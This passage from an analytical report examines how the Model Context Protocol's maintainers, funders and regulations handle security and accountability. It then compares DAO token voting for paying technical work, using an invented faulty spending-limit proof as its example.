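A waiting period is better at keeping out careless newcomers than patient attackers. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. The person who planted it had spent more than two years contributing useful work and winning the trust of the program's overstretched maintainer. MCP's rules would have required such a person to find sponsors, but a contributor that helpful would probably have succeeded.

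Lead maintainers hold their role for life, and only they can propose amendments to the governance rules. Amendments also need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. If both lead maintainers were wrong about a technical question, the governing board would have no formal way to overrule them. The licence allows other developers to copy the code and start a rival version. But a protocol is useful mainly because everyone uses the same one, so a split would make it less useful for all of them.

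The move to the Foundation changed technical control less than the announcements implied. The maintainers had already set up their hierarchy in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Nalley credits the Foundation's neutral governance for MCP Apps, an extension that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together and released in January 2026. But engineers at the two companies had published the proposal in November 2025, before the Foundation existed.

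### From a report to a release

Developers use MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. In April 2025, researchers at Oligo Security, a security software company, privately reported that a malicious website could use a flaw in Inspector to run commands on a developer's computer. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

The project's maintainers accepted the report and released a fix in version 0.14.1 on 13 June 2025, which made the program check that a request came from someone entitled to make it. No board voted on the fix. Oligo had paid for its own research and gained publicity from it. Anthropic still ran the project and employed the protocol's inventors, so it probably bore much of the cost of the fix, though nobody has published a figure.

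Users could learn of the flaw from the maintainers' security notice, published with the new version, and from public databases that many companies' software checks automatically. Oligo published its own account later in June, and the press covered it in July. The maintainers had no list of everyone who had downloaded the program, so they could not warn people directly, and a developer who missed the notice would have kept using the old version.

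Flaws in the specification are handled differently. Normally, an application's maker registers it in advance with each service it will use, so the service can identify who is asking for access. MCP lets applications and servers connect without prior contact. Paul Carleton, a core maintainer who works for Anthropic, explained at a conference in October 2025 that attackers could exploit this to trick users into granting them access.

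Changes to the specification need a written proposal, a sponsor among the maintainers and a public review, and the core maintainers then vote. One proposal, SEP-991, lets an application identify itself with a web address it controls, where the server can look up its details. The maintainers included this in the November 2025 version as a recommended method. It makes impersonation harder, but a user can still approve a request from a correctly identified application whose developer has lied about its purpose.

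Both changes came before the Foundation, so they aren't evidence of how well its members' fees pay for security. They do show that serious flaws in MCP could be corrected without a pooled fund, because a security company and a developer had their own reasons to pay. That works well for a popular protocol, but a less famous project may have no such volunteers.

### Heartbleed and unpaid review

Having separate boards for money and code prevents the funding board from voting a faulty change into the software, but reviewers may still lack the time to notice one. OpenSSL, which encrypts connections for much of the web, had this problem in 2014.

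A German doctoral student contributed a feature to OpenSSL at the end of 2011. His code did not check the length of a message, and the developer who reviewed it missed the mistake. For two years, attackers could have used the flaw, later named Heartbleed, to read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory. Engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million supposedly secure websites had been vulnerable.

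OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contracts brought in more, but always less than $1 million a year, and the clients mostly paid for features they wanted. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, and each could reasonably have assumed that somebody else was checking it.

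Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation announced a pooled fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or roughly $3.6 million in total. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. It also supported other neglected projects, such as software that synchronises computers' clocks. In 2020 the Linux Foundation moved the fund's work into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

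More money might not have prevented Heartbleed, since a paid reviewer can also overlook a missing length check, but it would have paid for a second person to review the code. The Google engineer who found the flaw was doing paid work, so companies evidently employed people who could have found it earlier.

The pooled fund also could not protect every important project. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program for recording events. A few volunteers maintained it, and companies had built it into a vast number of products. A fund can identify neglected software by counting how many other programs depend on it, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative tried to do, but it still has to choose which projects to pay for.

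The Agentic AI Foundation is far richer than OpenSSL was. Its Platinum members and 21 newer Gold members provide at least $7 million a year if they all pay the listed fees. It has one working group on security and privacy and another on identity and trust. Both are open to members at every level, but they only make proposals to the board and the technical committee. The Foundation does not appear to publish how much of its budget pays for reviewing code, and the member benefits it lists are mostly seats, events and publicity.

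By the start of September 2026, the board and the technical committee had approved Sandbox, a new entry stage for young projects. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) sets out its terms. A project needs working software, an active maintainer and either some sign of outside interest or a convincing case that it should exist. It gets basic infrastructure but "No funding, no marketing, no scanning". It has twelve months to apply for the next stage, which requires production use by at least two unconnected organisations and contributions from at least two organisations.

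Surtani, the Foundation's chief technology officer, argues that a neutral home can help early projects recruit more maintainers, and that rules are easier to introduce before a project has grown. He also warns that a project with a single maintainer and sudden popularity is in "the highest-risk position in open source". Sandbox admits such projects but leaves them without money for review. Paying for a full audit of every experiment would be wasteful, but automated scanning is cheap, and users may assume from the Foundation's name that somebody has checked the code.

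### What employers can influence

At least four of the eight people in MCP's core group work for Platinum members. David Soria Parra, a lead maintainer, and Carleton work for Anthropic. Clare Liguori, who joined in April 2026, works for Amazon Web Services, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported. Nick Aldridge, a former core maintainer, worked there too. Nick Cooper works for OpenAI and also sits on the Foundation's governing board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page, so he helps decide both the budget and the code.

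An employer cannot appoint a core maintainer, but it can effectively remove one by assigning the engineer to other work. A core maintainer who takes no part in decisions for six months may lose the role. An engineer who blocks a change their employer wants therefore risks being reassigned and losing the role, even though maintainers are supposed to put the project first under its rules.

There are good reasons to accept this. Few people understand the protocol well enough to run it, and most of them work for companies that use it and suffer when it fails. Including engineers from several rivals gives some protection, since OpenAI's engineer has no reason to approve a change that helps only Anthropic. That protection is weaker when all the companies want the same thing, such as releasing a popular feature before anyone has properly tested it.

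The rules could deal with part of this problem. A core maintainer who resolves a dispute inside one of MCP's working groups must not share an employer with either side. The maintainers could extend this rule to security reviews by requiring at least one reviewer of a major change to have no connection to the company that proposed it.

### What maintainers and companies owe to users

Anyone can use MCP's code and specification for free under the Apache License 2.0, which provides them "as is" and disclaims warranties and most liability for damage, as far as the law allows. A maintainer who approves a faulty change in good faith therefore usually owes users no compensation. Maintainers answer to the lead maintainers, who can remove them from the role, and to their employers, who can fire them.

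This arrangement is reasonable for volunteers, many of whom would stop giving their work away if they could be sued for every mistake. It is harder to defend for an engineer whose full-time job is to maintain software that brings in business for their employer, but the licence applies equally to both.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers, the companies that sell products containing the software. They must take care when choosing open-source components. If they find a vulnerability in one, they must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix they have written. Breaches of the main security requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

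The Act created a category with lighter duties for open-source software stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation would probably count as one for MCP's code. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and encourage people to report vulnerabilities. To the extent that stewards are involved in developing the software, they must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The Act applies in full from December 2027.

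The authorities can order a steward to correct its failures but cannot fine it under the Act. In Bovens's terms, the steward answers to a forum that can question it and demand changes but has only a weak penalty for a poor answer. The duties also concern procedure, and the Act does not require a steward to pay for reviewers, so a steward could have an excellent policy for handling reports and still host code that nobody had read carefully.

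Someone who is harmed would normally have to pursue the company that sold the product. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty open-source component. But they exclude free software developed outside any business. If a commercial agent connects to a hobbyist's free MCP server and the server leaks the user's files, the hobbyist may owe nothing, and the company that sold the agent could argue that its own product worked as designed.

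## Token votes on technical work in decentralised autonomous organisations

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), owners of its digital tokens usually vote on both its spending and its software. Anyone with enough money can therefore buy votes, whether or not they understand the work they are voting on. The Agentic AI Foundation, by contrast, gives its paying members no vote on the Model Context Protocol's code.

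### How a DAO pays for something

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money and rules in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1.6 million people took part in more than 13,000 DAOs in 2022 and together managed $16 billion.

A request for money often starts as a forum post, which members criticise and the author revises. The author then writes the formal proposal, including the ballot options and their order. Members vote over a set period, normally with one vote per token.

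If token holders vote on the blockchain itself, a smart contract can count the votes and send the money without further approval. But voting this way incurs a transaction fee, so most DAOs use an outside platform, usually Snapshot. Trusted members then make the payment by hand and could refuse to honour the vote. Either kind of vote can show that 60% of votes were in favour, but not that a piece of research is correct.

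*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of DAOs as finance, science, art, games, investment and public goods such as open-source software. AI safety is not on the list, and the closest use is science. VitaDAO, for example, funds research on ageing, including projects that other funders consider too risky. Its first award, in 2021, went to a University of Copenhagen laboratory looking for existing drugs that might lengthen life. As with safety research, most token holders can't judge this work for themselves, so VitaDAO has had a working group assess projects before the vote. Such a group can pick promising projects but can't know in advance whether their results will be correct.

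### Who votes

Most of the evidence on token voting comes from DAOs that run financial software, and it shows that few holders vote. *Slaying the Dragon* cites one estimate that DAO turnout averages about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. It also cites an estimate that DAO turnout has fallen to between 1% and 2%, though the two estimates may not measure turnout in the same way.

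Voting power is also concentrated. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain, using ownership records from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Even fewer people may decide a particular vote. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an average of three voters cast most of the votes on each proposal at Compound, a lending service.

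Some safeguards make the concentration worse. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register before they vote, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the tokens outside the treasury and staff schemes. Many people keep their tokens on exchanges, which generally don't vote. In 15 of the DAOs, holders who register must also lock up their tokens for a period, so that nobody can buy tokens just before a vote and sell them afterwards. This seems to work, since none of the DAOs with this rule had suffered that kind of attack. But holders who don't want their money tied up hand their tokens to intermediaries, who then control the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the voting power in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange.

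Delegation ought to help with technical questions because token holders can lend their votes to someone who understands the subject. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points out that Tally, a website for choosing delegates, lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but offers little guidance on what they stand for. Having many supporters also doesn't show that a delegate can check a proof.

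The person who writes a proposal has an advantage too, and in a vote on research funding that person may well be the researcher who wants the money. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023. The option the proposer voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points larger than otherwise similar options. About a third of this advantage came from the proposer's own tokens. The rest could mean that voters followed the proposer without checking, or that proposers mostly put forward proposals that already had support. In the largest financial DAOs, the advantage was smaller, at 27 to 33 points.

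### An invented vote on a faulty proof

Suppose a DAO with 1,000,000 tokens commissions a mathematical proof for $200,000. The proof is meant to show that a program will never let an AI agent spend more than $1,000 a day. A reviewer who owns 500 tokens finds that one step wrongly assumes the program's running total of spending is always up to date. If the agent sends two payments of $600 at the same moment, the program checks each against the old total and approves both, so the agent spends $1,200.

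The reviewer posts this on the forum, where anyone can repeat the test. Members then cast 300,000 votes on whether to pay the contractor. Three voters cast 180,000 of those votes in favour, and every other voter opposes the payment. It passes with 60%, although the three own 18% of all the tokens. The reviewer has about 0.17% of the votes cast.

Higher turnout could have changed the result. The opponents needed just over 60,000 more votes, or less than 9% of the 700,000 tokens whose owners did not vote. But the 30% turnout in this example is far above the averages researchers have measured. At 6.3% turnout, members would have cast only 63,000 votes, and a holder with about 3.2% of all tokens could have decided the result alone.

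Extra voters would also help only if they understood the reviewer's argument, since a majority vote cannot make the proof valid. The three voters might still have a decent reason to pay, such as keeping a good contractor for the repair. But other members could mistake the vote for acceptance of the proof and use the program to control real agents.

### Four ways to stop or limit the payment

The DAO could give technical experts a veto by using a smart contract that requires their digital signature as well as a successful vote. This would have stopped the payment, provided the three voters couldn't replace the experts. Electing the experts would not ensure that they were competent. Two of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect seven-member councils to six-month terms, and neither vets the candidates. Experts could also use the veto to block work for non-technical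 reasons, so the DAO should limit it to technical faults and require the experts to publish their reasoning.

Paying by milestone would have limited the loss. If, for example, the DAO had paid the contractor $50,000 at the start, $50,000 for an agreed specification and $100,000 for a valid proof, it would still have had half the money when the reviewer found the error. But if token holders had voted on whether the contractor had reached each milestone, the same three voters could have released the rest.

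A bonded challenge delays the payment for a fixed period, during which anyone can object by putting down a deposit. Suppose the challenger and the contractor each deposit $10,000 and the winner takes both deposits. A challenge that takes $2,000 worth of work to prepare is then profitable on average only if the challenger has more than a 60% chance of winning. This discourages frivolous objections and rewards people who find real errors, however few tokens they own. However, the reviewer would need $10,000 to spare, and somebody would have to judge the dispute. If the token holders judge it, the same three voters would again decide the outcome.

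Lido, a DAO that pools cryptocurrency deposits, has a related procedure called Easy Track. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* describes it as "optimistic", meaning that a decision takes effect unless enough token holders object in time. If blocking the payment in the example required objections from holders of 0.5% of all tokens, the reviewer would need allies with another 4,500 tokens.

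Lastly, the DAO could release the money only if a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof. These programs verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. A checker would have rejected the faulty step however token holders voted. But formal proofs take much more work to write, and they suit only mathematical claims. Most safety research, such as a test of whether a model deceives its users, produces evidence rather than proofs.

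A proof can pass the checker and still rest on a false assumption. The contractor could repair the faulty step by assuming that payments always arrive one at a time. The checker would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from that assumption, but the real program would still approve both $600 payments.

The specification may also be wrong. If it limits spending to $1,000 per calendar day, an agent can spend $1,000 at 11:59 pm and another $1,000 two minutes later without breaking the rule. The members may have wanted a limit over any 24 hours, but the checker cannot detect that mismatch.

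The best arrangement would probably give experts a veto over the specification and assumptions before anyone starts on the proof, then have a checker verify the proof's steps. The experts would have to read only a few pages, and token holders could still decide whether the work was worth $200,000.

### The DAO's loss in 2016

The DAO, the best-known early decentralised autonomous organisation, failed because its code did not do what its members wanted. In 2016 thousands of people put in roughly $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, so that they could vote on how to invest it. In June an attacker found a flaw in the withdrawal code, which sent members their money before reducing their balances. This let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly and take about a third of the fund.

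Some people argued that the withdrawals were not theft, because the code allowed them and the members had agreed to follow the code. Others replied that no member had meant to let a stranger empty the fund. They had time to argue because another rule in the code stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks.

The members couldn't recover the money by voting among themselves, so Ethereum's developers proposed changing the whole blockchain's software to move the ether to a contract from which members could withdraw it. A large majority supported the change in an informal poll of ether holders, though those who took part held only a small share of all ether. In July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted the change. A minority refused and kept the original record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

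The members' intentions prevailed only because the loss was large enough to prompt a change to the rules of an entire blockchain. A DAO that lost $200,000 on a faulty proof could not expect the same help.

### Who can be sued

American courts have treated DAOs as organisations subject to the law, not only as software. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down (CFTC, 2023). In a separate order, the CFTC found the founders liable for the DAO's debts as members. According to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, the CFTC reasoned that people who vote with their tokens have voluntarily joined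 in the group. The judgment against Ooki DAO is a weaker guide than a contested case because it was a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant fails to respond.

An earlier case is closer to the example because it concerned carelessness. After a phishing attack cost users of the bZx DAO their cryptocurrency, a California court ruled in March 2023 that its token holders could be liable for negligence as partners, according to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*.

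In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered who might count as a partner in a DAO. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 Lido tokens and sold them at a loss. The court let him proceed on the theory that Lido was a general partnership. In California, people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without meaning to, and each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Three investment firms stayed in the case because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in Lido's governance or planned to. The court dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because he had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

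The Lido ruling only allowed the case to continue. It left open whether the partners were the founders, everyone who had voted, or everyone who owned a token. A lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms still in the case, warned that posting in a forum might be enough to make someone liable. DL News reported both his warning and the view that such reactions were "overblown". The dismissal of Robot Ventures from the case gives the latter view some support.

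In March 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a suit that investors had brought against the exchange Uniswap, its founder and its financial backers over fraudulent tokens traded there. She reasoned that creating a place where fraud could happen is not the same as helping to commit it, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Exchange Uniswap Prevails In High-Profile Rug Pull Lawsuit* (2026). The decision protected the makers of software that other people had misused, so it doesn't settle whether token holders are liable for what their own DAO does.

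If the DAO in the example released the faulty program and a user lost money, the three large voters would be the obvious people to sue. The reviewer, who voted against the payment, could also be at risk if a court counted every voter as a member. A DAO that only funded research might not be a partnership, because it would not be a for-profit business. But the CFTC treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which needs only a common objective.

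Members can avoid much of this uncertainty by registering their DAO. Wyoming and Vermont allow a DAO to become a legal entity, as Pahari and colleagues note. If it becomes a limited liability company, its members normally risk only the money they put in, and anyone it harms can claim against its treasury. Wyoming has also created a form for nonprofit DAOs, which would suit a research fund better. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a properly formed entity would have protected the investors in the Lido case.

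### Open records and wide participation

Supporters of DAOs argue that public records let anyone check each proposal, vote and payment. This would improve on what some existing safety funders disclose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants without giving reasons, and the AI Safety Fund does not name its reviewers. In the example, an outsider could see when the reviewer objected and which three accounts outvoted everyone else.

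But most DAOs identify accounts by address rather than by name, so the three accounts could all belong to one person, perhaps even the contractor. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of who can say no requires a named person, and such a DAO could not meet it unless the voters chose to identify themselves.

Complete openness can also do harm. Tan and colleagues describe how ConstitutionDAO, which raised money to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, was at a disadvantage in the auction because everyone could see how much it had. A DAO that funded safety work would have a more serious problem if attackers learned from its forum about a flaw that nobody had fixed yet. Public voting may also influence the result, because Snapshot normally shows the proposal author's vote and the running total while voting is open, and later voters could follow the early ones. A DAO could easily fix that by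 hiding the votes until the end.

The case for wide participation is weaker. Thousands of members may well know more together than a small committee, but few of them vote, and a handful of large holders often decide the outcome. *Slaying the Dragon* suggests that AI agents could raise turnout by voting on their owners' behalf, but this would not necessarily mean that more people had checked the proof.

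For technical work, letting anyone object matters more than letting everyone vote. A single valid counterexample refutes a proof, even if the person who found it owns no tokens. A DAO's rules could therefore require an independent expert to rule publicly on any posted counterexample before a payment vote opens.
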